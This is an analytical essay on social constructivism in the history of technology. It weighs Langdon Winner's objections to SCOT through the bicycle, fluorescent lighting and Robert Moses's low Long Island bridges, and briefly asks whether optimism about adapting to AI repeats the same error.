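# Does social constructivism ignore the political force of artifacts, and does optimism about adapting to AI repeat the error?

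## What social constructivists claim about technology, and what their critics say is missing

Social constructivism is a family of approaches in the sociology and history of technology. Its practitioners explain why a machine, a building or a piece of software took the form it did by studying the groups who wanted it, what it meant to them and how they bargained with each other. They began publishing in numbers in the mid-1980s, in reaction to writers who habitually treated technology as if it came from outside society.

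The best-known objection, from the American political theorist Langdon Winner, is that constructivists leave out the political force of artifacts. In this literature, an artifact is anything people have made. It has political force because, once it is in place, its design or what people must do to keep it running can alter who has power and which choices remain open.

### Two determinisms

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and then determines the shape of society. A famous example is the stirrup, which the historian Lynn White credited with bringing about feudalism. As MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) retell the argument in *Introductory essay*, a rider without stirrups who swung a sword too hard was liable to fall off his horse. Stirrups held him in the saddle and made possible a new kind of mounted combat, which required long training, armour and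 war horses. Only a society reorganised around a landed warrior class could pay for those.

MacKenzie and Wajcman treat this as a parable. The stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest, and even among the Franks the effect depended on other conditions, such as a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth. They still think determinism is partly right as a theory of society, because technology does matter to how people live together. But they reject its theory of technology, which assumes that technical change happens by itself. They complain that people who believe this ask how to adapt to new technology and stop asking how to shape it.

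Social determinism is the opposite view, that social forces explain everything important about a technology and its effects, so the artifact's own properties make no difference. The philosopher Philip Brey (2005), in *Artifacts as Social Agents*, illustrates both views with the contraceptive pill. In one account, the pill gave a generation its sexual freedom. In the other, a revolution was already under way, and people made the pill important through the meanings they attached to it and the practices they built around it. Brey lets both sides agree that the changes would not have happened without the pill. That is a large concession for a social determinist, because a pill that failed to prevent conception would hardly have had the same effect, whatever meaning people gave it.

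### From false beliefs to failed machines

Constructivists took their method from the sociology of scientific knowledge. Sociologists had tended to look for social causes only when scientists believed something false, as if good reasoning and the facts were enough to explain true beliefs. In 1976 the sociologist David Bloor argued for symmetry, the principle that the same kinds of cause should explain true and false beliefs. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, give the example of X-rays and N-rays. A French physicist announced in 1903 that he had found N-rays, a form of radiation that other physicists soon decided did not exist. A historian who applies symmetry may not say that physicists accepted X-rays because X-rays are real but accepted N-rays because of ambition or national pride.

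Scholars disagree about how large a part nature plays in such an explanation. MacKenzie and Wajcman read Bloor as keeping the material world among the causes of all belief, along with psychology and social life. Pinch and Bijker describe a stricter programme, which explains why people accept or reject a claim by looking to the social world and not the natural one. In an earlier survey, *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, Brey finds two reasons for the stricter version. The first is that analysts have no independent access to the world, so they cannot judge who is right in a scientific dispute. The second is the constructivists' conjecture that the world does little or nothing to settle such disputes anyway. The first reason concerns method, so analysts could still follow the stricter programme even if the conjecture proved false.

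Pinch and Bijker carried the method over to machines, with the bicycle as their main technical case. A machine that works took the place of the true belief, and a machine that fails took the place of the false one. Their approach, the social construction of technology or SCOT, rests on three terms:

- *Interpretive flexibility* is the fact that different groups see different things in the same artifact, so that its design and its success are open to dispute.
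- A *relevant social group* consists of people who share one meaning of an artifact and who therefore count in explaining its design.
- *Closure* is the point at which dispute over a design ends and people take one version for granted.

According to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a researcher finds the relevant groups by looking for people who mention the artifact in the same way. Klein and Kleinman (2002) explain in *The Social Construction of Technology* that, in SCOT, closure is reached and designers stop when the relevant groups accept that the artifact works for them, whether or not it works in some objective sense. Sometimes declaring that no problem remains is enough, which Pinch and Bijker call rhetorical closure.

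Schulz-Schaeffer, Böschen and colleagues (2006), in *Introduction*, summarise constructivists as holding that people regard an artifact as functional because it has succeeded. Most people would say the reverse, that a technology succeeds because it functions well. MacKenzie and Wajcman think the constructivist view underplays the part of the material world, but they agree that historians should explain why a technology works and not just accept that it does. A machine may outperform its rivals today because people adopted it early and engineers then spent decades improving it while neglecting the alternatives.

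### How far constructivists go

Brey's survey divides social constructivism into a strong variety, a mild variety and actor-network theory. The charge of ignoring artifacts fits some of these much better than others.

SCOT belongs to the strong variety. Its practitioners avoid any appeal to what an artifact is really like, including its efficiency and intrinsic effects. They can still speak of impact, but in an unusual sense, which Wiebe Bijker illustrates with fluorescent lighting. The groups involved considered several versions of the lamp before settling on a high-intensity daylight lamp, and settling on it obliged them to adopt new theories, goals and practices. Bijker counts these changes in the groups' shared outlook as the lamp's social impact. He attributes them to the version people agreed on, not to any property of the lamp itself.

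The British sociologist Steve Woolgar, whom Brey also places among the strong constructivists, compares machines to texts. Users read them in different ways, one reading comes to prevail, and analysts should not declare which reading is correct. If a historian says that twentieth-century kitchens had room for only one worker and so discouraged couples from sharing the chores, on Woolgar's approach that is one more reading, perhaps an unimaginative one. What looks self-evident about a kitchen is, on this view, itself a social achievement that could change. Brey grants that two inventive people might manage in a small kitchen, but he thinks twenty could not and sees little to gain from refusing to say so. That seems right. Woolgar's caution is useful against careless analysis, but if analysts must treat every physical limit as an open question, they cannot use any physical limit to explain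 anything.

Actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law developed, starts from the opposite complaint, that SCOT explains technology only through what human groups do. Its followers extend symmetry to things, describing them in the same terms as people. If hotel guests keep leaving the front door open, the manager can hire someone to shut it or fit a mechanical door closer, and Latour describes both as delegating a task. A traffic light directs traffic only together with electric cables, roads, vehicles and drivers who have learned to stop at red.

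Latour clearly takes artifacts into account. Brey worries instead that if people and door closers are actors in the same sense, the theorist cannot single out people as responsible or oppressed, and it becomes unclear what "politics" refers to.

The remaining, mild variety is usually called the social shaping of technology. Its proponents, including MacKenzie and Wajcman, study social influences on design while accepting that machines have real properties and effects. MacKenzie and Wajcman say they chose the word "shaping" partly because "construction" can wrongly suggest that there was nothing solid to construct. They also open their collection with an essay by Winner. Brey therefore takes the strong variety, and SCOT above all, to be the main target of Winner's attack on constructivism in the early 1990s.

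### The objection of 1980

Winner (1980) made his original argument in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, four years before Pinch and Bijker's paper introduced SCOT. He directed it at social scientists' common advice to pay attention to the social or economic system around a technology, because the technology itself is not what matters. He calls the theory behind this advice the social determination of technology.

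He begins by agreeing with much of it. The maxim corrects people who write about "the computer and its social impacts" without asking who developed the computer, who deployed it and for what. It also counters naive technological determinism, and he thinks anyone who has not noticed that social and economic forces shape technology has not understood much about it.

But Winner objects that, "taken literally," it "suggests that technical things do not matter at all." A researcher who follows it would identify the powerful people behind a technical change and stop there. Social scientists would find that comfortable, because their existing models of interest groups, bureaucracies or class struggle would explain machines as well as they explain taxation or welfare policy. Winner, however, thinks there is something distinctive about technology to study. He defines politics as "arrangements of power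 and authority in human associations" and argues that the characteristics of some technical objects directly affect those arrangements. Sometimes a particular design settles a dispute within a community, as he claims the low parkway bridges on Long Island did. Other technologies seem to require one kind of political relationship, or at least to suit it unusually well.

Winner offers this as a "necessary complement to, rather than a replacement for" social explanation. But his objection depends heavily on the words "taken literally". He names nobody who holds the maxim in its literal form, and the objection doesn't apply to someone who merely recommends looking at the social system first. In these opening pages he refutes social determinism. Whether he also refutes SCOT depends on whether declining to mention an artifact's properties, as a rule of method, amounts to denying that they matter.

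### Effects, power and permanence

People on both sides of this dispute tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that artifacts have effects, that those effects shift power, and that they cannot be undone.

The claim that artifacts have effects is the easiest to defend. A locked door stops a person without a key, whatever that person thinks about doors. Sociologists sometimes use the term affordances for the actions that an object's properties make possible or rule out for a given user. Some constructivists use the word for *perceived* possibilities, which reopens the argument over whether an object's effects depend on how people interpret it. An artifact can have an effect even if that effect also depends heavily on its surroundings. Brey recounts that in the Spanish village of Ibieca, running water and washing machines let people do their laundry at home. Many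 preferred to, the public fountain and washbasin fell out of use, and ties between the villagers weakened. The plumbing made it possible to stay indoors but did not force anyone to, and on Brey's account nobody in Ibieca gained authority over anybody else as a result.

One example of technology shifting power is the McCormick reaper works in Chicago, a case Winner takes from the historian Robert Ozanne. In the mid-1880s the factory installed largely untested pneumatic moulding machines at an estimated cost of $500,000. Its head, Cyrus McCormick II, was fighting the iron moulders' union, and unskilled workers could run the machines. The castings were worse than before and cost more to make. The company abandoned the machines after three years, but by then the union was gone. Brey rightly points out that the machines could have this effect only in a factory where skilled workers had a union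 to break, but the machines were still part of how McCormick broke it.

The McCormick story also shows that removing an artifact does not necessarily reverse its consequences, since the equipment lasted three years and the defeat of the union outlasted it. Winner generally holds that choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, until "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". But his own essay contains a counterexample. Buses, buildings and pavements had long shut many disabled people out of public life, mostly through neglect, yet by 1980 an organised political movement had led Americans to start redesigning and rebuilding them.

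Economists call this hardening lock-in, a state in which past adoption makes leaving a technology costly even when a better one exists. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose inventors arranged the letters to keep the keys of mechanical typewriters from jamming, and which survived long after that problem disappeared. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt the usual lesson. They argue that the evidence that other layouts are faster is ambiguous at best, and that the makers of a plainly superior rival can sell it below cost for a while, or a government can subsidise it. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept much of this but add that people seldom know for certain which technology is better, so the safe course is to keep improving the one they already have. Lock-in is therefore a cost, sometimes a very high one, but it need not give anyone power over others, and in the case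 of QWERTY it does not.

Constructivists and their critics can also agree that technologies become hard to change. In a passage that Brey quotes, Bijker writes that after closure, groups have invested so much in an artifact that its meaning becomes hard to change, and that the artifact may then, "naively spoken", determine social development. He can accept that technologies become fixed in this way and still deny that their own properties are the reason.

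A version of this dispute now arises over artificial intelligence. Some writers, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, see AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, and expect institutions to have the time and means to keep its harms manageable. Winner said the social explanations of his day left out how technologies themselves affect power and later choices. Do these writers leave out the same effects of AI, or do they take them into account and judge them slow enough to correct?

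## The bicycle: the standard case of social construction and the objections to it

Pinch and Bijker's study of the bicycle became the standard demonstration of SCOT. They deny that the modern bicycle's success over the penny-farthing is explained by its being safer and easier to ride, which is the explanation most people would give. Critics have returned to the study ever since, often with facts about cycling that it left out.

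### From the high wheel to the air tyre

In the 1870s British cyclists rode the Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing, which had pedals attached to a very large front wheel. Each turn of the pedals turned the wheel once, so makers built bigger wheels for more speed. The rider sat high, almost over the front axle, so a stone or a rut could pitch him over the handlebars.

Pinch and Bijker start with the people who wanted this machine or objected to it. Athletic young men with money rode it for sport and to impress onlookers in the park. Older men wanted transport and thought it dangerous. Women had the same reason to fear a fall, and long skirts and Victorian ideas of modesty kept most of them off the high saddle. Pinch and Bijker also include anti-cyclists, who had no wish to ride and sometimes threw stones at cyclists.

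Each group saw different problems, and each problem had several possible solutions. To prevent falls, designers moved the saddle back, put the small wheel in front, or, as Henry Lawson did in 1879, drove the rear wheel with a chain so that the front wheel could be smaller. To let women ride, makers could alter the machine, women could alter their clothes, or the public could come to accept women in trousers. Pinch and Bijker list such moral solutions alongside the mechanical ones.

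By the late 1890s, "safety bicycle" meant a machine with low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres, and people had begun to take these features for granted. Bijker (1990), in *Do not despair*, uses this change to date the invention, looking for the point at which writers stop adding qualifications when they mention the machine. He concludes that the invention took eighteen years, from 1879 to 1897, and was not an isolated event of, say, 1884.

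The air tyre matters most for the theory. John Boyd Dunlop, a vet in Belfast, made his in 1888 to cure the vibration that bothered riders of low-wheeled machines on rough roads. Racing cyclists on high wheels did not see vibration as much of a problem. Many engineers thought the tyre impractical, many other people thought it ugly, and spectators laughed when it first appeared on a racing track. Then riders using it began to win, and serious racers soon used nothing else.

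Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem. The racers accepted the tyre as a way to go faster, not as a cure for vibration. UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of American university teaching notes, still presents the episode this way, with the "need for speed" settling a dispute that began over comfort.

Their example of rhetorical closure is an advertisement that promised riders almost complete safety on the Facile, a high-wheeler with a somewhat smaller front wheel. Engineers knew its rider still sat high and well forward. If enough customers believed the advertisement, the argument about safety would end even if people still fell off.

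### Did the safety bicycle win because it worked?

Bijker later argued that if the Ordinary had simply been a dangerous machine that did not work, it should have failed in the market, but that for a particular group of users it was a "well-working Macho machine". He concluded that one object of metal, wood and rubber is better understood as several artifacts, one for each meaning that a relevant social group attaches to it. He therefore insisted that a machine's working is the result of its acceptance and cannot explain that acceptance.

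Part of the constructivist account is plainly correct. A machine works for some purpose, so a historian who says that the safety bicycle worked better has to say for whom. To a racer in 1880, the high-wheeled Ordinary was the better machine. If we treat it as a silly detour on the way to the modern bicycle, we judge it by the needs of people who were not yet buying bicycles.

But the groups disagreed less than Bijker suggests. Both the young men and the older men knew that the Ordinary threw its riders. The danger put the older men off and attracted the young ones, because riding a dangerous machine proved their nerve. They agreed about what the machine did but not about whether that was a fault. This is a real form of interpretive flexibility, but it shows only that the groups judged one machine differently, whereas Bijker's argument requires that there were two machines.

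The air tyre raises the same difficulty. Racers decided that speed would be the test, but not that the tyre would pass it. A different group might have chosen comfort or price. If riders on air tyres had kept losing, it is hard to see how anyone could have redefined the tyre as a device for winning. Klein and Kleinman point out that Bijker writes of the rhetorical power of speed without explaining what makes rhetoric powerful. In this case, the most likely explanation is that riders on air tyres beat the sceptics in races.

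Klein and Kleinman see the same problem in another constructivist study. In *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, Ronald Kline and Trevor Pinch (1996) ask why the early movement against cars in the rural United States collapsed, and answer that the advantages of the car "became all too clear cut". Klein and Kleinman say this is odd, since constructivists usually insist that nothing about a technology is clear-cut. It suggests that even experienced constructivists find it hard to explain why people changed their minds without mentioning what the machine could do.

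Performance does not always decide which design succeeds, however. In 1933 the French rider Francis Faure broke the record for distance cycled in an hour on a recumbent, a low bicycle that its rider pedals while lying back. The following year the sport's governing body, the Union Cycliste Internationale, excluded recumbents from its races, although it allowed the air tyre, which was also fast. The recumbent has remained marginal ever since. Pinch and Bijker are right that speed counts only where people agree to count it, but here the governing body could decide for everyone, and their account has no obvious place for that kind of authority.

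The details of who wanted what in 1885 are also less certain than the confident retellings suggest. In 2002 the cycling historian Nick Clayton complained in *SCOT: Does It Answer?* that Pinch and Bijker had used unreliable secondary accounts, and they published a defence. Klein and Kleinman take many of their facts about cycling from John Woodforde's *The Story of the Bicycle* (1970), which Pinch and Bijker had also used.

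### What the bicycle did once people had it

Winner criticized constructivism in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, a 1993 article in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*. The black box is a technology whose inner workings scholars ignore. Winner credits constructivists with opening it and with studying particular machines closely, then makes four objections. He directs them at constructivism in general, so it isn't obvious how well each one applies to the bicycle.

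His first complaint is that constructivists explain how technologies arise but show almost no interest in what a new artifact means for communities, daily life or the distribution of power.

This is true of the bicycle study, which ends when the design settles. By then the bicycle was already having social consequences. The American suffrage campaigner Susan B. Anthony told a journalist in 1896 that cycling had done more to emancipate women than anything else in the world. She was presumably exaggerating, but a woman who could ride to the next town without asking anyone for a carriage had gained some independence, and the ride was much easier on a low machine with air tyres than on an Ordinary. Pinch and Bijker's account includes women because their needs influenced the design, but it doesn't cover how the design then benefited them.

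Demand for bicycle tyres, and later for car tyres, fed a worldwide rubber boom in the 1890s. In the Congo, which King Leopold II of Belgium ran as a private possession, his agents and the companies he licensed forced villagers to collect wild rubber, taking hostages and killing people who failed to deliver enough. The tyre was far from the only cause, since Leopold's regime had been seizing ivory before it seized rubber. Still, a history of the air tyre that covers only Belfast and the racing track leaves out the Congolese villagers, whom the tyre affected most.

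Trevor Pinch largely conceded this objection in a 1996 review of the field, which Klein and Kleinman quote. He accepted that critics who find too little about social structure and power in SCOT "have a point", but denied that this was an inherent limitation. He said that early SCOT work dealt with the design end of technology and tended not to look at the wider forces around it.

Pinch's study with Kline supports him to some extent, because it follows the car into use. Farmers adapted their cars into mobile power sources. Women drove, but the convention that men were the technical experts kept them out of this redesign. Researchers can therefore use SCOT's concepts to study what happens after a product leaves the factory, and Winner's complaint, in its simplest form, is about where Pinch and Bijker ended their analysis.

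Part of the objection still holds, though. To say that the low frame helped women to travel, an analyst has to treat the frame's height as a cause. Bijker's rule makes this difficult, because it tells the analyst to explain why an artifact works by the fact that people accepted it. A constructivist could rightly reply that low frames helped women only in a society that made them wear long skirts, but the explanation still has to include the frame's height. Without the rule, SCOT would lose little of its history of bicycle design, and researchers could say what effects bicycles had.

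### Groups that nobody counted

Winner next asks who decides which social groups are relevant. Some people will feel the effects of a technology but have no say in it, and others may have been deliberately shut out. There may also be important choices that nobody debates. He thinks constructivists have repeated a mistake that political scientists made a generation earlier.

Those political scientists were called pluralists. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations. Different people prevailed on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that Dahl had looked only at open disputes, and that people also exercise power when they keep an issue from being raised. In their example, a professor resolves to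 attack a long-standing policy at a faculty meeting but then says nothing. A researcher who studied only the votes at that meeting would find no conflict.

A decision that nobody made is hard to study. Matthew Crenson found a way to do it in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls on air pollution in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and which depended on the company, waited until 1962, a delay that was visible only because East Chicago had acted. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had kept the subject off Gary's agenda for years without the company having to do much.

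SCOT has the same weakness as Dahl's study if its researchers look only at groups that took part in the argument. Pinch and Bijker's bicycle study does better than one would expect from Winner's objection. It counts women and anti-cyclists as relevant groups, though most women could not ride the Ordinary and anti-cyclists did not want to. People at the time talked about both groups in connection with bicycles.

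Woodforde describes the first buyers as young men of means, including clerks, schoolmasters and dons, and says that labourers could not afford some of the earliest machines. Klein and Kleinman conclude that designers could not have taken labourers' wishes into account. Workers might have wanted a cheap, sturdy machine to ride to work, but because no maker could profit from that wish, it left little trace in the cycling press.

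The way SCOT researchers look for groups makes such gaps likely. Bijker recommends that a researcher "roll a snowball" by asking a few participants who else matters, then asking those people, and so on until no new names come up. Klein and Kleinman point out that if every participant ignores a group, the researcher will probably miss it too. They compare the 1984 account of the bicycle, which rests mainly on two kinds of potential customer, with the one in Bijker's 1995 book, *Of Bicycles, Bakelites, and Bulbs*, which includes manufacturers, Parliament, advertising and gender norms. The two men had no way to learn from the procedure in 1984 that these were missing. Bijker advises researchers who worry about omitted groups to use their judgement, which is sensible but does not help them notice a group they have never heard of.

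The damage is easier to see in Bijker's study of fluorescent lighting. Lamp manufacturers and electricity companies settled on a high-intensity lamp that protected sales of both bulbs and power. A rival high-efficiency design would have let households buy less electricity. Bijker remarks in passing that the public was not informed. Klein and Kleinman treat this as the main fact to explain, because a few well-organised firms controlled who could join the discussion, while millions of scattered customers could only choose whether to buy the lamp.

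An absent group can matter in two ways, and Winner's objection covers both. The lamp's customers matter to the *explanation*, since their absence is part of why the companies chose as they did. The Congolese villagers probably had no influence on the shape of the tyre, so a historian can explain its design without them, but they matter when we *assess* it. Pinch and Bijker could fairly reply that they never set out to assess the tyre. They have no such reply about the lamp, because there the search procedure can miss a cause of the design it is supposed to explain, which makes the objection a valid criticism of the method. To fix this, Klein and Kleinman propose starting with categories that earlier research has found useful, such as producers, consumers and labour, and then checking which are missing and why.

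### Money, rules and "technological frames"

Winner also thinks that constructivists focus too much on the immediate needs and problems of particular groups, when the dealings between those groups may reflect something deeper, such as the class relations that Marx thought drove industrial change. Stewart Russell had made a related point in his 1986 reply to Pinch and Bijker, *The Social Construction of Artifacts*. In a passage that Klein and Kleinman quote, he argues that an explanation must show not only what different groups think of an artifact but also "what they are able to do about it", and so has to cover their resources and their place in society.

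Klein and Kleinman try to make this usable for researchers. They define structures as formal and informal "rules of play" that give some people more resources than others and limit what each can do. They then suggest questions about such rules for every term in SCOT. Who could join discussions of the design? Did one group depend on another for something essential, and so accept closure on a design that did not suit it? Could a bicycle manufacturer have made racers accept a feature they disliked by threatening to withdraw sponsorship? Klein and Kleinman claim only that SCOT gives nobody a reason to check whether this happened, not that it did.

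They also list the resources that help a group to get its way, and most of these are easy to find in the history of cycling:

- **Economic resources.** Rich enthusiasts bought enough bicycles to let manufacturers experiment with new designs.
- **Political resources.** Cyclists lobbied Parliament for better roads. Once coroners, magistrates and police officials were riding bicycles too, the highway authorities felt obliged to listen.
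- **Cultural resources.** A group has an advantage if it can appeal to what most people already take for granted. Manufacturers did not need women to demand modest machines, because they shared the same ideas of modesty.
- **Technological legacies.** A group can gain support for a new design by linking it to a popular older one, or damage it by linking it to something that people dislike.

Advertising links money to culture. Klein and Kleinman say that Pinch and Bijker seem to assume bicycles were attractive in themselves, although makers were using energetic campaigns, riding schools and practice courses to create demand. The charge is surprising because constructivists are supposed to be suspicious of inherent qualities, but on this evidence it is fair.

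Other scholars had already placed SCOT's analysis in a wider context without giving up its approach. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, accepts much of the original analysis and links the constant redesign of mountain bikes to manufacturing's shift from standardised mass production to more flexible methods. He uses that shift to explain the relevant social groups as well as the bicycles.

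Bijker's own answer is the *technological frame*, the set of goals, theories, rules of thumb, testing methods and model artifacts that members of a group come to share as they deal with a technology. It makes some actions easy to think of and others difficult. Bijker wants it to explain both change and stability, since people build the frame through their interactions and it then restricts what they do next.

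Bijker expects the kind of innovation to depend on how many frames are dominant. When no group dominates, as in the early years of the bicycle, he expects many innovations, some of them radical, and an inventor succeeds by recruiting people to a new way of seeing the problem. When one group dominates, it defines both the problems and the acceptable solutions, and innovation becomes conventional. When two entrenched groups have rival frames, they look for a design that fits both, and he explains the high-intensity lamp this way.

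This partly answers Winner's objection, because a frame limits what the people inside it can do. But a frame exists only among people who deal with a particular technology, whereas Victorian ideas about women were much older than the bicycle and applied to much more than cycling. Klein and Kleinman therefore argue that frames must draw on values already present in the wider society, and they criticize Bijker for not showing how.

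Bijker's critics want him to explain artifacts by who already held power, and he refuses on principle. General Electric, which feared competition and bad publicity, managed to bring out a fluorescent lamp despite resistance from the electricity companies, but it had to make the version that suited them. Bijker thinks that asking which side was more powerful assumes what needs explaining, because the distribution of power took shape along with the lamp. He objects in the same way to Marxist accounts that take class relations as given.

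He has a point if "the powerful group won" means only that the group which won must have been powerful. But Klein and Kleinman mean things that a historian can identify before the outcome is known, such as who held patents, who could pay for advertising and whom the law excluded. Bijker's own paper also removes most of the disagreement. He allows researchers to hold some parts of the world fixed while they study changes in others, as he did with General Electric in his study of the lamp. Klein and Kleinman ask for much the same when they propose to stop the process at a given moment and see what is affecting what. A historian of the bicycle may hold the distribution of wealth in 1880 fixed without believing that it was natural or permanent.

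In his 1995 book Bijker did develop an account of power. He distinguishes semiotic power, which lies in meanings people take for granted, from the everyday practices through which people build up those meanings or use them against each other. He also argues that outsiders can only take or leave a finished artifact, while insiders have plenty of room to adjust it but can hardly imagine doing without it. This comes close to what Winner means by the political force of artifacts, since Bijker is describing whose choices an artifact narrows and how. Klein and Kleinman think the account comes too late in the book and is too vague to be of much use, and Bijker never applied its two kinds of power to the bicycle. The ban on recumbents would have been an obvious case to try, because a few officials imposed their own idea of a proper bicycle on everyone who wanted to race.

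I therefore think the neglect of class and money is mostly a fault in how people used SCOT. A researcher can identify a relevant social group and still ask how rich its members were.

### Taking sides

Winner's last objection is that constructivists take no moral or political position on the technologies they describe, and even seem to disdain taking one. He thinks interpretive flexibility, which began as a rule for research, turns into indifference. In the article, he also answers Woolgar's criticisms of his claims about the Long Island bridges.

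Pinch and Bijker describe the young men's and the older men's views of the Ordinary with equal respect. No reader is likely to think they should have condemned anyone, but the same neutrality would be harder to accept in a history of the rubber trade.

Bijker had dealt with this complaint before Winner published. Bijker gave his paper at a conference in Indiana in April 1990, and a revised version appeared in *Science, Technology, & Human Values* in 1993, before Winner's article came out that year. He was answering Russell, who had said that a relativist method leads to political relativism on matters such as the loss of skilled work and the democratic control of technology. Bijker compares himself to Voltaire, who was accused of destroying morality by denying God and supposedly replied that plenty of things were still forbidden, only for reasons not found in the Bible. A researcher can explain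 a machine's history without saying whose view of it is correct, and then take a political position on other grounds.

He also defends constructivism as politically useful. Dutch technology studies grew out of a radical "science and society" movement of the early 1970s, and he describes the academic work of the 1980s as a detour "to collect ammunition" for its struggles. He argues that citizens who believe technology follows its own logic will leave it to experts, but may demand a say if they learn that a design could have been different. He admits, however, that few constructivist studies had been presented with this aim, and he wonders whether the detour has gone on long enough.

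Winner's critics accused him of misunderstanding relativism. Mark Elam replied to him in the same journal in 1994 with *Anti Anticonstructivism or Laying the Fears of a Langdon Winner to Rest*. The title echoes *Anti Anti-Relativism*, a lecture in which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz attacked the fear of relativism without defending relativism. Eduard Aibar similarly argues in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* that Winner wrongly assumes people need a non-relativist foundation to judge and act. Aibar also recalls hearing the philosopher Karl Popper link relativism about science to the fall of Western civilisation.

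I think Bijker and Aibar are right that a researcher can use SCOT and still have political convictions. Feenberg does so openly in *Critical Constructivism*, combining studies of particular designs with the Frankfurt School's criticism of modern society. It is also unclear why a method for explaining designs should supply its own moral principles, when we do not ask this of economic history.

But to blame someone for a machine's effects, we usually have to say what the machine did, and here Bijker's rule about working causes trouble again. His own paper contains an example. On 16 October 1989 he and Pinch drove through Oakland, California, on a double-decked freeway that carried commuters over the homes of people too poor to own cars. The next day an earthquake brought it down. Bijker describes how the collapse exposed what the freeway consisted of, including pillars without spiral reinforcement,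 a repair that had lacked funds and a resident who shouted on television that drivers had always looked down on people like him. He uses this to illustrate what constructivists do when they take a technology apart. But the pillars were already too weak on 16 October, when hardly anyone was thinking about them, and anyone who wants to hold the highway authorities responsible has to be able to say so.

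## The low bridges of Long Island: can a design carry a political purpose?

Nobody supposes that California's highway authorities wanted the Oakland freeway to fall down. Winner's best-known example in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* is a set of bridges that, on his account, did the harm their builder intended. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls it the only immediately plausible case Winner gives of someone wanting a particular social order and designing an object to produce it. (Cyrus McCormick had a purpose for his moulding machines too, but he bought them and did not design them.)

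Winner writes that some two hundred bridges cross the parkways of Long Island, east of New York City, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and that the city's buses stood twelve feet high. Robert Moses, who built roads, parks and bridges in and around the city from the 1920s to the 1970s, supposedly chose the height to keep buses off the parkways. White families with cars could then drive to Jones Beach, his celebrated seaside park, while poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly relied on public transport, could not go that way. Winner adds that Moses vetoed a railway extension to the beach. Winner thinks that many of Moses's structures embody inequality in concrete and steel, and that people eventually see them as just part of the landscape.

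### Caro's two witnesses

Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Joerges traced the claim about the bridges to two interviews in that book and found no earlier source.

Sidney Shapiro, who worked closely with Moses and became chief engineer and general manager of the Long Island State Park Commission, told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Caro, as quoted in NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, adds that bus passengers therefore had to travel on local roads, which made the trip discouragingly long. Buses also needed permits to enter state parks, and Black groups that chartered buses found permits very hard to get, especially for Jones Beach.

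The other witness, a regional planner called Lee Koppelman, was driving along a parkway when he noticed how low one of the bridges looked. He bought a yardstick, measured the next bridge at eleven feet at the kerb, and decided that he knew what Moses had intended.

Koppelman measured the bridges with a yardstick and confirmed that they were low, which nobody disputes. But he guessed the reason from their height, decades after Moses built them, so Shapiro is the only witness to what Moses wanted. Shapiro was in a good position to know, and he described Moses's plans with approval, so he had no obvious reason to invent something discreditable. However, he was talking to Caro more than forty years later, and nobody has produced a document to support him.

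The permits have received much less attention than the bridges, though they may matter more. Park officials would not have needed to refuse permits to chartered buses if the bridges had stopped every bus from arriving. If Caro is right about the permits, officials were directly responsible for much of the exclusion, and the bridges at most made the journey longer.

Moses was still alive when Caro's biography of him came out, and he issued a 23-page statement in reply, which the planning scholar Geoff Boeing (2021) transcribed in *We Live in a Motorized Civilization*. Moses called the biography "full of mistakes" and Caro a snooper. Caro had accused him of spending money on roads that could have gone to public transport, and Moses answered that he had never been in charge of mass transit. This does little to clear him, because a parks commissioner can stop a railway branch to his beach without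 running the railways.

### Joerges's case against the story

Joerges lists himself among the scholars who repeated the story approvingly, as he did in a 1988 article. He later grew suspicious of it and wrote to American engineers and historians. They told him that parkways generally excluded commercial traffic, including buses, whatever the height of their bridges.

Timothy Davis, who studied American scenic roads and corresponded with Joerges, dated the rule to the nineteenth century. Designers thought of a parkway as a long, thin park with a pleasure drive through it. They kept out heavy wagons, and usually horse-drawn omnibuses too, because these damaged the surface and disturbed the peace visitors came for. Park authorities naturally applied the same rule to motor vehicles. Joerges heard of only one exception, the road from Washington to George Washington's home at Mount Vernon, where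 bus operators won access after a long argument. He concludes that Moses could hardly have let buses onto his parkways even if he had wanted to.

The rule also offers an innocent explanation for the low bridges, since it makes little sense to pay for clearance that no permitted vehicle needs. Kenneth Jackson, a historian at Columbia University, gave the same explanation when the *Washington Post* checked the story in 2021. In extracts in History News Network's *Fact Check*, he writes that "Caro is wrong" and that Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, attributed their height to cost. Shapiro's memory of an instruction to stop buses and Vollmer's explanation may both be right, because Moses could have chosen the cheaper design and been pleased that it kept buses out.

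Joerges is less convincing about the other routes to the beach. He notes that a railway had served Long Island since 1877 and that many ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways. This shows that the parkways were not the only way to get there, but Caro did not claim they were. He said that buses had to use slower roads, and a traveller with one free day and small children might well give up on a beach that took too long to reach. The railway did not run to Jones Beach, because Moses had vetoed the branch line. Joerges mentions the veto but does not accept Caro's view of the motive.

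Joerges says that few poor Black people seem to gather at the beach even now that many more Black New Yorkers have cars. He admits that he did no survey and is relying on correspondents' impressions. One of his footnotes offers better evidence. In 1951 Moses told the mayor of New York that an 80-cent one-way fare was keeping people away and driving more low-income families to Coney Island, which was badly overcrowded. The fare would have had this effect whatever the height of the bridges. The remark also fits poorly with the idea that Moses was determined to keep such families out, although he was unlikely to admit that in a report to the mayor.

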